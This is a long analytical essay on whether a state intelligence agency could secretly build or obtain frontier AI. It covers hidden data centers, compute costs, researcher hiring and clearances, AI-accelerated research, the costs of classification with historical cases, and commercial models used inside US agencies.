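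- **Heat.** Nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat, and drones with thermal cameras can help to show whether a site is operating. Some designs are less obvious than others. Amazon's standard data center has no fans that are easy to see from outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips, although Epoch expects this to become less practical as chips use more power.
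- **Construction.** Sites below 100 MW often escape notice, so an agency could build ten of them instead of one Colossus 2. This would suit experiments and running copies, which can take place separately. A single large training run is harder to split because the chips have to exchange results constantly.
- **Chip orders.** Chipmakers had delivered the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s worldwide by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Buying enough for a Colossus 2 would have meant hiding about 7% of that. A new customer with such an order would attract attention in a shortage, but Amazon or Microsoft could add it to their own orders.

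A state could probably hide a program best by running it in a company's data center. Epoch can often tell who owns a site but not who uses it or how much of it they use, because the contracts are often secret. Outsiders could photograph the building, estimate its power correctly and publish the result under the company's name.

There is also a lot of hardware that nobody outside the industry has located. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The 99 sites in its overview have a capacity of 15.7 GW. If these are 46% of the total and the rest uses similar chips, about 18 GW is missing from the overview. Even at 79%, about 4 GW would be missing, enough for four sites the size of Colossus 2. Much of the missing capacity is surely in smaller commercial data centers, but the public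 record is too incomplete to rule out a large secret one.

China has less hardware to hide. Huawei's site in Horinger, one of the country's largest known AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Renting, taking over or copying

An agency can rent computing power instead of owning a data center. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Most of the agencies' classified AI work already runs on Amazon's cloud, and in 2025 Amazon announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government services. At Epoch's average cost, that would pay for 1.3 GW, more than Colossus 2 had in August 2026. The upgrade also covers other kinds of computing and other parts of the government, but it shows that a company can invest capital that the intelligence budget could not easily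 provide.

Renting could also avoid the delays in building classified data centers. An agency could train a model on public data in a commercial data center, under another organization's name, then move its parameters to a classified network and train it further on secret data. Epoch AI notes that the frontier labs probably do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so capacity exists outside them. The agency would still have to pay rent without the customer fees that help a lab cover such costs, and trust the cloud company's staff.

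In an emergency, a government could order companies to hand over their data centers, and it would not need to give many orders because a few companies control so much of the hardware. But a takeover would be hard to keep secret because customers notice when capacity disappears. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was so short of chips that Claude had outages and the company sometimes rationed it at peak hours. If the government had taken a large data center from Anthropic then, millions of people might have felt the effect within days. A takeover could quickly give a state a great deal of computing power, but it could hardly sustain a secret program for years.

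The cheapest way to get a frontier model is to copy the files that contain its parameters, which costs almost nothing compared with training the model. A lab could hand the files over, or a foreign state could steal them, much as Chinese hackers obtained the Equation Group's tools. Even an agency that copied an unreleased model on the day the lab finished it would only be level with the lab.

The agency would still need chips to run the model, which the classified networks lacked in May 2026. It also would not learn from the parameters what the lab had tried, what had failed or what the lab planned to do next. Unless the agency had a large research program of its own, it would fall behind again when the lab finished its next model.

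### Waiting for prices to fall

An agency could wait for frontier performance to become cheap. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. This matters for operations because an agency with a limited number of chips can soon run many copies of a model that only a lab could afford to run widely when it was new.

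The estimate concerns the cost of using models, and the cost of training them may fall at a different rate. But suppose it also falls 13-fold a year and that an agency spends a fixed fraction of what the leading lab spends. The agency can then afford to train a given model some time after the lab did:

lag in years = log(lab's spending / agency's spending) / log(13)

With half the lab's budget, the agency is about three months behind. With a tenth it is 11 months behind, and with a hundredth about 22 months. These lags are surprisingly short, but they are underestimates because part of the fall in cost comes from methods the labs keep secret. An outsider's costs fall more slowly unless it finds the same improvements or gets them from a lab.

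In this calculation, an agency with a smaller budget than the lab never gets ahead, however long it waits. Falling prices help both, so the model the agency can afford this year is one the lab could afford last year, and the lab has since spent its larger budget on a better one. To lead, the agency would need to get more out of each chip. With a tenth of the lab's budget, it would need a secret method that made its computing ten times as effective to draw level, and twenty times as effective to be three months ahead.

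## Researchers, data and AI-assisted research

An agency with fewer chips than a frontier lab might try to compensate with better researchers, data that no company has, or AI that does part of the research.

### Pay, clearances and citizenship

Until the late 1970s, a mathematician who wanted to research ciphers had few possible employers besides the NSA and its allies. An AI researcher today can choose among several companies that pay far more than the government.

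The main federal pay scale tops out at $197,200 at Fort Meade in 2026 (Jones, *NSA Jobs*). OpenAI pays research scientists between $245,000 and $685,000 before stock and bonuses, according to federal filings (Shibu 2026, *Here’s How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*). Even the top rate for senior federal officials, $253,100 (OPM, *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*), is near the bottom of that range. OpenAI's stock awards add an average of $1.5 million per employee (Fore 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). In 2025, Meta offered some recruits up to $300 million over four years (*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*).

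The intelligence budget could cover high salaries. Five hundred researchers at $2 million each would cost $1 billion a year, about 1% of what Congress appropriated for intelligence in fiscal 2025. Pay rules are the obstacle, but a determined government could get around them by making exceptions or hiring through a contractor. Giving recruits enough chips for their experiments might be harder.

New recruits also wait six months to a year on average to be hired, according to the NSA's *Apply Your Expertise To The Mission*. A Top Secret clearance alone averages 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision, ClearanceJobs reported in 2026. Some official figures are much lower because they measure something else. The 57 days in the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* is an average for the fastest 90% of investigations and excludes the decision.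 Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* gives 205 days for the whole process in early fiscal 2026.

A researcher who accepts an offer in January might therefore start in September. The delay would badly slow an agency trying to catch up quickly, but it matters less to a program that has existed for years. An agency can also retrain its own mathematicians, who already have clearances.

Citizenship is a firmer limit, because the NSA hires only Americans. *OpenAI OpCo, LLC H1B Salaries* (Ellis, 2026), a compilation of filings for skilled foreign workers' visas, lists 188 research scientist positions at OpenAI for 2026, with a median salary of $360,000. Anyone who needs such a visa is ineligible for a job at the NSA. A filing does not always lead to a hire, but 188 is a large number for a company with 2,700 employees, according to the same source.

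All of this hinders a large program more than a small one. Cocks solved GCHQ's problem within six weeks of joining, and an agency might still recruit someone like him who finds a better way to train models. But building a frontier model also takes many people with experience of large training runs, and most of them work for the labs.

### Whether anyone would notice researchers disappearing

Outsiders can detect a secret program when its scientists stop publishing. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on uranium. He found none, and saw that the leading nuclear physicists in the West had stopped publishing on the subject. He wrote to Stalin that April to warn that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. His inference was correct, though Stalin did not depend on it because Soviet spies were reporting the same thing.

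The same method would work poorly for AI. Researchers at frontier labs already keep their best work secret, so a researcher who stops publishing has most likely joined a company. Outsiders would have to look for researchers who leave a lab and don't turn up at another.

A large move of well-known AI researchers into secret government work would be hard to miss. The labs compete for the same few people and would soon notice if a hundred of them stopped answering recruiters. Journalists also follow these careers closely. The moves that made news during Meta's hiring spree were between companies, and no comparable move into government has become public. This is fairly good evidence against a large secret program staffed by well-known researchers.

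It is much weaker evidence against a program staffed by others. An agency could hire people straight out of graduate school, before anyone in the industry has heard of them. It could also give clearances to researchers at a lab and have them work on a secret project there. The NSA is already considering clearances for company staff who do sensitive cryptographic work. Nobody would disappear in that case, but the lab would know about the project and would probably learn as much from it as the agency did.

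### What data each side has

The value of an agency's secret data depends on how developers use data. Developers first train a model on text, most of it public. They then give it tasks whose results software can check, such as repairing a program, and train it to make the approaches that worked more likely. For tasks that software cannot check, they train it on people's ratings of its answers.

| Data | Who has most of it | Value for general ability | Value for hacking |
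|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted calls and messages | Agencies | Small, except for rare languages and jargon | Moderate: shows how targets' systems and staff work |
| Private exploits | Agencies and their suppliers | Small | High |
| Records of real intrusions | Agencies and security companies | Small | High |
| Conversations with users | Labs | High | Moderate |
| Coding environments with automatic checks | Labs | High | High |
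| Ratings and corrections at scale | Labs | High | Moderate |

Intercepted messages are plentiful, but they mostly contain the same kind of language as public text and rarely show whether anyone solved a problem correctly. They would help a model understand a regional dialect or a foreign army's abbreviations, but would do little to improve its mathematics.

Exploits are much better training material because a computer can check them by running the attack on a test machine. But an agency's collection may be small. The private group that Ablon and Bogart studied had exploits for only about 200 flaws, far fewer than public records list for a few popular products. The agency's examples are individually more valuable because they show how to combine several flaws against a well-defended target.

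Records of real intrusions are harder to replace. They show what an attacker does after breaking in, which steps set off an alarm and how long administrators take to react. Labs can simulate some of this, but a simulation contains only the defenses its designers thought of. In one test described in The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a model took more than 240 actions to break into a simulated version of the network of Equifax, a credit-rating company that hackers breached in 2017.

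The labs' data are more useful for a general model. Every week, hundreds of millions of users show the labs which requests their models get wrong, although many business contracts forbid training on customers' data. An agency could build its own coding environments without secret information, but it would need a great deal of engineering and computing power. It could get some of the benefit through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The Cipher Brief notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek transferred the reasoning ability of a large model to smaller ones this way. Distillation can bring an agency's model close to the one it copies but is unlikely to take it far beyond.

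American law also restricts what the agencies can do with their data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order to target someone in the United States, and further rules limit how agencies keep and share information about Americans whose messages they pick up while targeting foreigners. A 2014 law generally bars them from keeping intercepted private communications for more than five years, with exceptions that include foreign intelligence and encrypted messages.

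These rules predate large language models and fit them badly. A model can memorize passages from its training data, so an agency that has to delete a message after five years may also have to worry about a model that can still repeat it. The law interferes least with data about hacking, which would help an agency most, because an exploit or a log of the agency's own operation need not contain anyone's private conversation.

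### How a model speeds up work on its successor

Suppose a lab finishes a strong model in January, keeps it internal, and its researchers start using it the same day. The model writes code for experiments, finds bugs in failed training runs, adjusts settings and produces training data. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists much the same tasks for Google. The researchers can therefore test more ideas each month and waste less chip time on broken experiments. They finish the next model sooner, or make it better, and that model then helps with the one after it.

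Computing power and human judgment limit AI-assisted research. If an experiment needs a thousand chips for a week, writing its code faster doesn't reduce that requirement. People also have to decide which experiments are worth running until models can do this well.

The best outside evidence about the size of the effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

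They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main calculation used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

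Readers cannot check the central conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it redacted information that could speed up other developers. The benchmarks are also a weakness, because the best models already answer most of the questions correctly and the tasks are tidier than real work.

Anthropic's own figures are close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two and that one of its indicators implied 1.97. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, reached a similar result from the amount of code Anthropic's staff were merging per day, which was eight times the 2021 to 2024 level. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's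 output. This assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, and some colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Doubling each researcher's output also wouldn't make the whole lab twice as fast if everyone were waiting for chips.

Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at released models can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but the unreleased models rule that out. An agency that judged the labs by their products would have underestimated how fast it needed to move.

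Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant "end-to-end" acceleration of AI research in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, although AI was automating some parts of it. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work more than doubled between April and September, to 91%, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

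In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in DeepMind's recent progress. Both statements could be true. AI might do a lot of the work while each further improvement gets harder to find, so the overall pace stays the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. The interview came after Google released four models in about five weeks, and accounts of it don't include a measurement of the speed-up, so the October finding is better evidence for the period it covers. The feedback may also be stronger at Anthropic than at Google.

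### How far an outsider falls behind

An agency loses more from late access to models if each model greatly speeds up the research that leads to the next. Suppose a lab and a state program start with equally good researchers, the same number of chips and the same knowledge. The lab finishes a new model every six months and releases it six months later, and each model speeds up research by the same factor over the previous one. The state program can't build models as good, so its researchers use the released ones, which keeps them one model behind the lab and slower by that factor.

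With a factor of 1.5, the lab works at 1.5 times the original speed in the first half-year, then at 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 times in the next three. The state program works at 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times the original speed over the same periods. In two years, the lab does what would have taken 73 months at the original speed, and the state program does what would have taken 49.

| Speed-up from each new model | Lab's progress in two years | State program's progress | State program's lag | Lag if the lab releases nothing |
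|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 31 months' worth | 28 months' worth | 2 months | 7 months |
| 1.3 | 48 months' worth | 37 months' worth | 4 months | 24 months |
| 1.5 | 73 months' worth | 49 months' worth | 5 months | 49 months |

The lag is the time the state program needs to reach the point where the lab was after two years. As long as the lab releases every model after six months, this lag cannot exceed six months, because the program repeats the lab's progress half a year later. The difference in ability still grows, since the lab gets more done in each of those months.

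If the lab stops releasing models, the program's research stays at its original speed and its lag keeps growing. This case is more worrying for an agency in late 2026, when staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future models internal.

METR's estimate corresponds very roughly to the middle row. If research doubled in speed over a year and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made it about 1.8 times as fast, or 1.3 times for each half-year. Google's October report would put its lab nearer the top row or below it. One year's speed-up is also weak evidence that the next will be as large.

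Sharing models would remove most of this disadvantage. If the lab gave the program each model on the day it was finished, both would work at the same speed. Access 30 days before release would reduce the maximum lag only from six months to about five, provided the agency could use the model for research as well as testing.

Stealing a model could help nearly as much for a while. The Cipher Brief warns that China could use stolen internal models to automate its own AI research or to produce training data. In the example with a factor of 1.5, suppose the lab releases no models, but the program steals the newest one after a year. In two years, the program would do 52 months' worth of research instead of 24 months' worth, slightly more than if it had received every model six months late. It would need to steal again to keep up, because the lab would go on improving its models.

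These figures assume that the program can run as many copies of the model as the lab does. A lab can have many thousands of copies working on its research at once, and an agency short of chips would get much less help from the same model.

Stronger models could eventually make the shortage of cleared researchers less important, because an agency could use copies of a model for work it can't hire people to do. METR's findings suggest that in October 2026 models could not yet do this for the most important parts of training. If they become able to, access to the best model and enough chips to run it will matter more to a state program than its ability to recruit.

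## Whether classification slows research

An agency with enough chips and researchers to compete with a frontier lab would still have to do the work in secret. A team whose training runs keep failing may have to solve a problem that another team solved last year, because neither is allowed to know what the other is doing. Outside experts can't point out mistakes in work they haven't seen. Security officials have to approve new software or hardware before the team can install it on a classified network. When the team succeeds, few people can build on the result, just as nobody outside GCHQ could improve its public-key methods until academics reinvented them.

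Secrecy also has advantages. The leaders of a secret program can concentrate money and people on one goal without defending it in public. Their researchers don't have to publish papers or please customers.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

The best measurements of these effects come from patents. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, about one in 25. They covered subjects such as radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography. An inventor who received an order could not appeal or get a patent, and risked up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. Most orders stayed in force until November 30, 1945, when the government lifted all but a few hundred at once.

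Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that common end date to estimate how secrecy affected later inventions. Gross compared long periods of secrecy with short ones, since an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. A simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would have been misleading because officials had picked out the more important inventions. For each year, Gross measured how often later patents cited the secret ones, relative to other patents from the same field and year.

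Among inventors without a wartime research contract from the government, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern. The difference came from citations in patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and then it faded. This suggests that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that people did not permanently forget the secret inventions.

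Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross took 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war and searched for them in the catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. The evidence covers only one company, and its customers may have found substitutes.

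Some firms moved to other subjects. The larger the share of a firm's patent applications that the government had made secret in a field, the less likely the firm was to patent in that field after the war. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small firms. AI labs might respond similarly if the 2026 pause in their cryptography work turns into lasting restrictions.

However, Gross found no effect on citations to patents from government research contractors. This may be because contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with others in the war effort. A state AI program would be more like these contractors than like an isolated firm, so the 15% figure probably overstates the harm to its own research. Gross also couldn't tell whether secrecy slowed invention overall, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after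 the war.

### How long secrets last and what they cost

In 1970 a task force of scientists considered whether the Pentagon was keeping too much of its research secret. In its report, Defense Science Board (1970), the task force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay hidden from potential enemies for perhaps five years on average. For vital information, it advised against counting on more than one year. It thought the Pentagon could usefully cut its classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90%.

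These numbers were the judgments of experienced people, including the nuclear physicist Edward Teller, rather than a count of actual secrets. They fit some of the NSA's hacking tools fairly well, since Chinese hackers copied one within about a year. Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of public view for 16 years, but a foreign agency might have discovered it much sooner.

The task force was especially critical of "special access" rules, a form of compartmentalization. It thought these rules were more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs because they kept out too many competent people. It also noted that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder to recruit the best scientists, who would be isolated from their peers there. One member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre in ten years if this continued.

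An agency can provide some criticism of classified research internally. The Black Vault's *Journal of Defense Research* describes a classified journal that began publishing peer-reviewed defense research in 1969. But only people with clearances can read or review such papers.

The task force thought secrecy was most worthwhile for detailed designs and production techniques, which companies also hide from competitors. Frontier labs hide the equivalent details of how they train their models, so they too lose outside criticism and repeat one another's work. Their losses are probably smaller than an agency's, because they can hire without waiting for clearances and their users quickly find faults in released models.

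Secrecy also creates extra paperwork. In the Lithuanian archive of the KGB, the Soviet security service, about 34% of the surviving management files from 1954 to 1982 were about handling secret documents, according to *Costing secrecy* (Harrison 2015). The records that tracked secrets were themselves secret, so officials had to track them too. If 100 secret documents require 20 records, those 20 require four more, and so on, up to a total of 25 records. According to *Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison 2013), American rules largely avoided this for much of the Cold War because a reference to a secret document was not classified unless it revealed something secret.

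In 2010 the three US departments that did most of the federal government's secret work spent an amount equal to 3.1% of the direct costs of that work on protecting secrets. Harrison calls the comparison highly preliminary, and neither figure in it measures research. But if paperwork and guards added only a few percent to an American AI program's costs, they would hardly slow it. Most of the harm would come from researchers being unable to get help, which budgets don't record.

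Fear of punishment can add to the harm. Under a 1947 Soviet law, officials could face long prison terms for revealing secrets, even by accident. The locations of labor camps were secret, so a camp commander who ordered food could not legally tell the supplier where to deliver it. Officials spent years on workarounds because nobody would take responsibility for approving a solution. American penalties are milder, but a researcher who is unsure of the rules may still decide not to ask a colleague for help.

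### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project shows that people can do very difficult research quickly in secret. It went from laboratory research in early 1943 to atomic bombs in August 1945. Its head, General Leslie Groves, wanted each person to know everything needed for his job "and nothing else", according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Managers divided up blueprints so that no one could work out what a plant was for, and most workers did not know exactly what their own plant made.

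The rules also limited what scientists at different sites could tell each other. In June 1943, Groves approved an agreement between the laboratory in Chicago, which worked on nuclear reactors, and Los Alamos, which designed the bomb. It named the people who could exchange information and specified what they could discuss. It ruled out subjects including production reactors, weapons and the project's schedules.

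Inside Los Alamos, scientists could talk much more freely. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave people access to documents that would help them work better, and did not regulate conversation. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a weekly colloquium at which scientists discussed technical problems. Groves complained that they talked too much about the overall project, but compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. He still forbade discussion of engineering details at other sites and of production schedules, although Los Alamos needed this information.

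The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by 18 months. He said nobody realized that the project could make enough uranium-235 for a bomb, because the people who knew the relevant facts were in different compartments. There is no way to test his estimate, and he had long been a critic of the policy. But James Franck, a physicist who thought the secrecy had been necessary, also said it had wasted talent and "precious time". Groves believed that compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them on their own tasks.

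The freer exchange at Los Alamos carried a risk, since two of its scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Soviet agents also got information from Berkeley and Chicago, so stricter rules at Los Alamos might not have kept the project secret from the Soviets.

Secrecy did protect the project from ordinary politics. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, calls the secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because Groves could count on money as long as the White House supported him. He spent about $2.2 billion, pursued three unproven processes at once and skipped the usual pilot plants. In 1944 officials briefed seven congressional leaders, who helped keep most other members from learning what they were funding.

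The project also had advantages that a secret AI program would lack. The Defense Science Board's task force pointed out that most of the best American scientists and engineers worked full-time on classified defense research during the war. So even a narrow compartment could draw on a wide range of talent. No company was trying to build a bomb, so none could hire those people away or finish first. In AI, most of the experienced people already work for companies at or near the frontier, and those companies spend more on computing than the government spends on intelligence.

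### Trailblazer

The NSA's Trailblazer program also had generous funding and little public scrutiny, but it produced almost nothing. The agency launched it in 1999 to find important messages among the two million pieces of data it took in every hour. For *System error*, a *Baltimore Sun* investigation, Gorman (2006) interviewed 25 intelligence professionals, who said that after six years and an estimated $1.2 billion, the NSA had a few isolated tools and enough schematic drawings to cover most of a wall. The agency cancelled the program in 2006, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *National Security Agency*.

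Groves had one definite goal, but Trailblazer's initial plan listed more than 1,000 priority items. The program passed through several divisions of the NSA, and each new set of leaders changed the design. The agency's inspector general found no evidence of specific priorities and couldn't trace all the spending. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress did not want to cut anything connected with terrorism, so it kept funding the program.

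Secrecy was probably not the main cause of the failure, since public software projects also fail because of vague goals and weak management. Some people in Congress noticed the trouble, and Congress took away the NSA's power to sign large contracts without the Pentagon's permission. But Gorman reports that the problems got little public attention because the program was so secret and technical.

The lack of customers may have mattered too. Another NSA team was developing ThinThread, a cheaper program with a similar purpose. An expert who had been briefed on a classified Pentagon report from 2004 said the report found ThinThread more promising and quicker to deploy. NSA managers disagreed and cancelled ThinThread. If the two programs had been commercial products, customers could have tried both and bought the better one.

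Trailblazer is in some ways a closer precedent for a secret general-purpose model than GCHQ's mathematical work. It was a large engineering project that depended on contractors, computing equipment and huge amounts of data, and a few clever people could not have completed it. But one failed program can't show how often the NSA fails at such projects.

### Which programs outsiders hear about

The public learned about Trailblazer's failure slowly and only in part. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) notes that many people its auditors interviewed asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals from management. According to Type Investigations (2013), the Pentagon declassified parts of the audit in 2011 but blacked out how much money the NSA had wasted. The Pentagon's website still lists another report, the Inspector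 General's *Trailblazer Program (Classified)* (2006), without its contents.

People who expose such failures may also face prosecution. The Justice Department charged Thomas Drake, a former NSA official, under the Espionage Act but later dropped those charges. Most of them concerned documents related to his help with the audit, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*.

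The Manhattan Project has official histories and museums. Agencies like to celebrate a success once the secret is no longer useful, but they have little reason to publicize a failure, and even less to write about a small, competent team that was always two years behind industry. A list of famous secret programs will therefore overrepresent the ones that led.

Suppose that 20 secret programs have ended, of which five led the public field and 15 lagged. If outsiders eventually learn about four of the leads and three of the lags, it will look as if 57% of the programs led, when the true share is 25%. In general:

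known leads / known lags = (all leads / all lags) × (share of leads disclosed / share of lags disclosed)

Undisclosed successes have the opposite effect. If outsiders learned of only one of the five leads and still knew of three lags, they would calculate the correct share, 25%. If they learned of none of the leads, they would conclude that secret programs never led.

Agencies have had decades to disclose their successes from the 1940s and 1970s, so those cases probably make secret programs look better than they were. Any lead from the past few years is probably still secret. The old successes are therefore poor evidence that states usually lead, and the shortage of known recent ones is little reason to think they have stopped.

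Secretive governments benefit from a similar bias. Harrison points out that outsiders can see what an autocracy achieves but usually not what it spent or wasted, so it looks more efficient than it is.

### Models that learn too many secrets

Compartmentalization is a particular problem for AI because much of a model's value to an intelligence agency would come from connecting facts in different files. Before September 11, for example, the NSA had collected more than 30 hints of an impending attack, but they sat unnoticed in its databases. A model trained on every file might have connected some of those hints.

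Such a model would also let users get around the rules on who may know what. During training, the content of the documents affects parameters throughout the model, so nobody can mark one part as open to Iraq analysts and another as closed to them. In Erik German's *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon’s most closely guarded secrets* (2026), the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond imagines an Iraq analyst asking for the real names of American agents in Asia. Emily Harding, also formerly of the CIA, calls the problem "kind of a Catch-22", because a model trained on too little can't do its job. The agency could also lose secrets from every compartment at once if somebody stole the model.

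The usual solution is to keep secret documents out of the model's training data and store them in secure libraries. When an analyst asks a question, software searches only the libraries the analyst is cleared for and passes the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The system can then delete the exchange. German reports that several companies sell such systems to the US government.

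This solves most of the access problem, but the model learns nothing lasting from the secrets. It also can't connect a hint in one compartment with a hint in another unless the analyst is cleared to see both. People are most likely to miss these connections, since few have access to both compartments.

An agency could instead train a separate copy of a model for each compartment. Each copy could learn its subject thoroughly, but the agency would have to test them all and retrain them whenever it adopted a better base model. Analysts often have access to several compartments, and covering every possible combination of ten would require 1,023 models (2^10 − 1).

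A cheaper method is to share one model and train a small set of additional parameters for each compartment. The system would load only the sets that the analyst is allowed to use, so ten compartments would need ten sets. But separately trained sets may not work well together, and none will have learned how facts in different compartments relate.

The agency could also follow the example of Los Alamos and let a small group use a model trained on material from every compartment. Members would need clearance for all the compartments and would have to check each answer before passing it on. They might find important connections, but they could answer only a small share of the questions from thousands of analysts.

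These difficulties matter less for other kinds of models. An agency can train a general model on public text, and it can train a narrow tool on the files of one compartment. Compartmentalization mainly hinders training a model on everything the agency has collected, which no company could do.

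## Commercial models inside US intelligence agencies

Most of the general models that officials and journalists have described inside US intelligence agencies come from companies. An agency can use such a model to search secrets that it keeps in separate libraries. How agencies get these models and how easily they can lose access to them give some indication of whether the government has anything better of its own.

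### From the company to the analyst

An agency first signs a contract that sets the price and the uses the company permits. Security officials then have to approve the product. For unclassified work, the model can stay on the company's computers, and the agency reaches it through a service authorized under FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud software. For secret work, a copy has to run on a classified network. Agency staff or company engineers connect the model to the agency's files and tools, and may adapt it to particular tasks before analysts start using it.

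The time this takes varies enormously:

| Model | What happened | Time after public release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | In May 2024 Microsoft offered it for top-secret networks | About 14 months |
| GPT-5.6 | In August 2026 federal customers could use it through a FedRAMP-authorized service | About 1 month |
| A version of Gemini | In 2026 the Pentagon integrated it | 4 days |
| Mythos Preview | By April 2026 the NSA was using it | Before any public release |

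The true delay for GPT-4 was longer, because the product still needed approval for classified work when Microsoft announced it (Bajak, 2024, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*). An unnamed Pentagon official gave the four-day figure for Gemini while defending the department's speed to *The New York Times*, whose story The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). An integration that quick probably relied on an existing contract and security approval, and it may not have involved a classified network.

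Policy can delay a model even when the technology is ready. In April 2026 the White House budget office told agencies that it wanted safeguards in place before it would consider giving them a modified version of Mythos, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that in June several senior federal technology officials were still frustrated by the lack of guidance. A White House directive that month told defense and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay, which suggests that delay was common.

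Some of the caution was deliberate. John Beieler, then the top AI official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak in 2024 that nobody could guarantee a model no longer contained a particular piece of information. He did not want the agencies to deploy a model quickly and discover two or three years later that it contained something unexpected.

### Osiris and the first large contracts

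In 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, a Silicon Valley contractor called Rhombus Power used generative AI to summarize evidence about Chinese fentanyl trafficking for an operation called Sable Spear. This gave American agencies an early lead in using generative AI, but the technology belonged to a private company and the data were unclassified.

By May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, which the CIA had built using models from several companies. It wrote annotated summaries of unclassified material and let analysts ask follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, would not name the companies. He said the agency was trying all the major models and not committing to any, partly because they kept overtaking one another.

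An agency with a better model of its own would have had less reason to follow that race so closely. But Mulchandani declined to say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks, so Osiris is evidence only about work the agency was willing to discuss.

In December 2023, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, asked outsiders to propose a new type of generative model that companies did not yet sell. Its director of innovation said that existing models "don't understand the basics of geography".

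Much larger agreements followed in July 2025, when the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million was less than 2% of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on computing in 2026. The contracts could pay for extensive use and adaptation of existing models, but not for building a rival frontier model.

Anthropic offered Claude for Government, a version of its model that it modified for classified networks. The military used the company's tools in Maven, a system that helps analyze intelligence and suggests airstrike targets. A March 2026 report indicated that the Pentagon had also used Claude before and during the war with Iran, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

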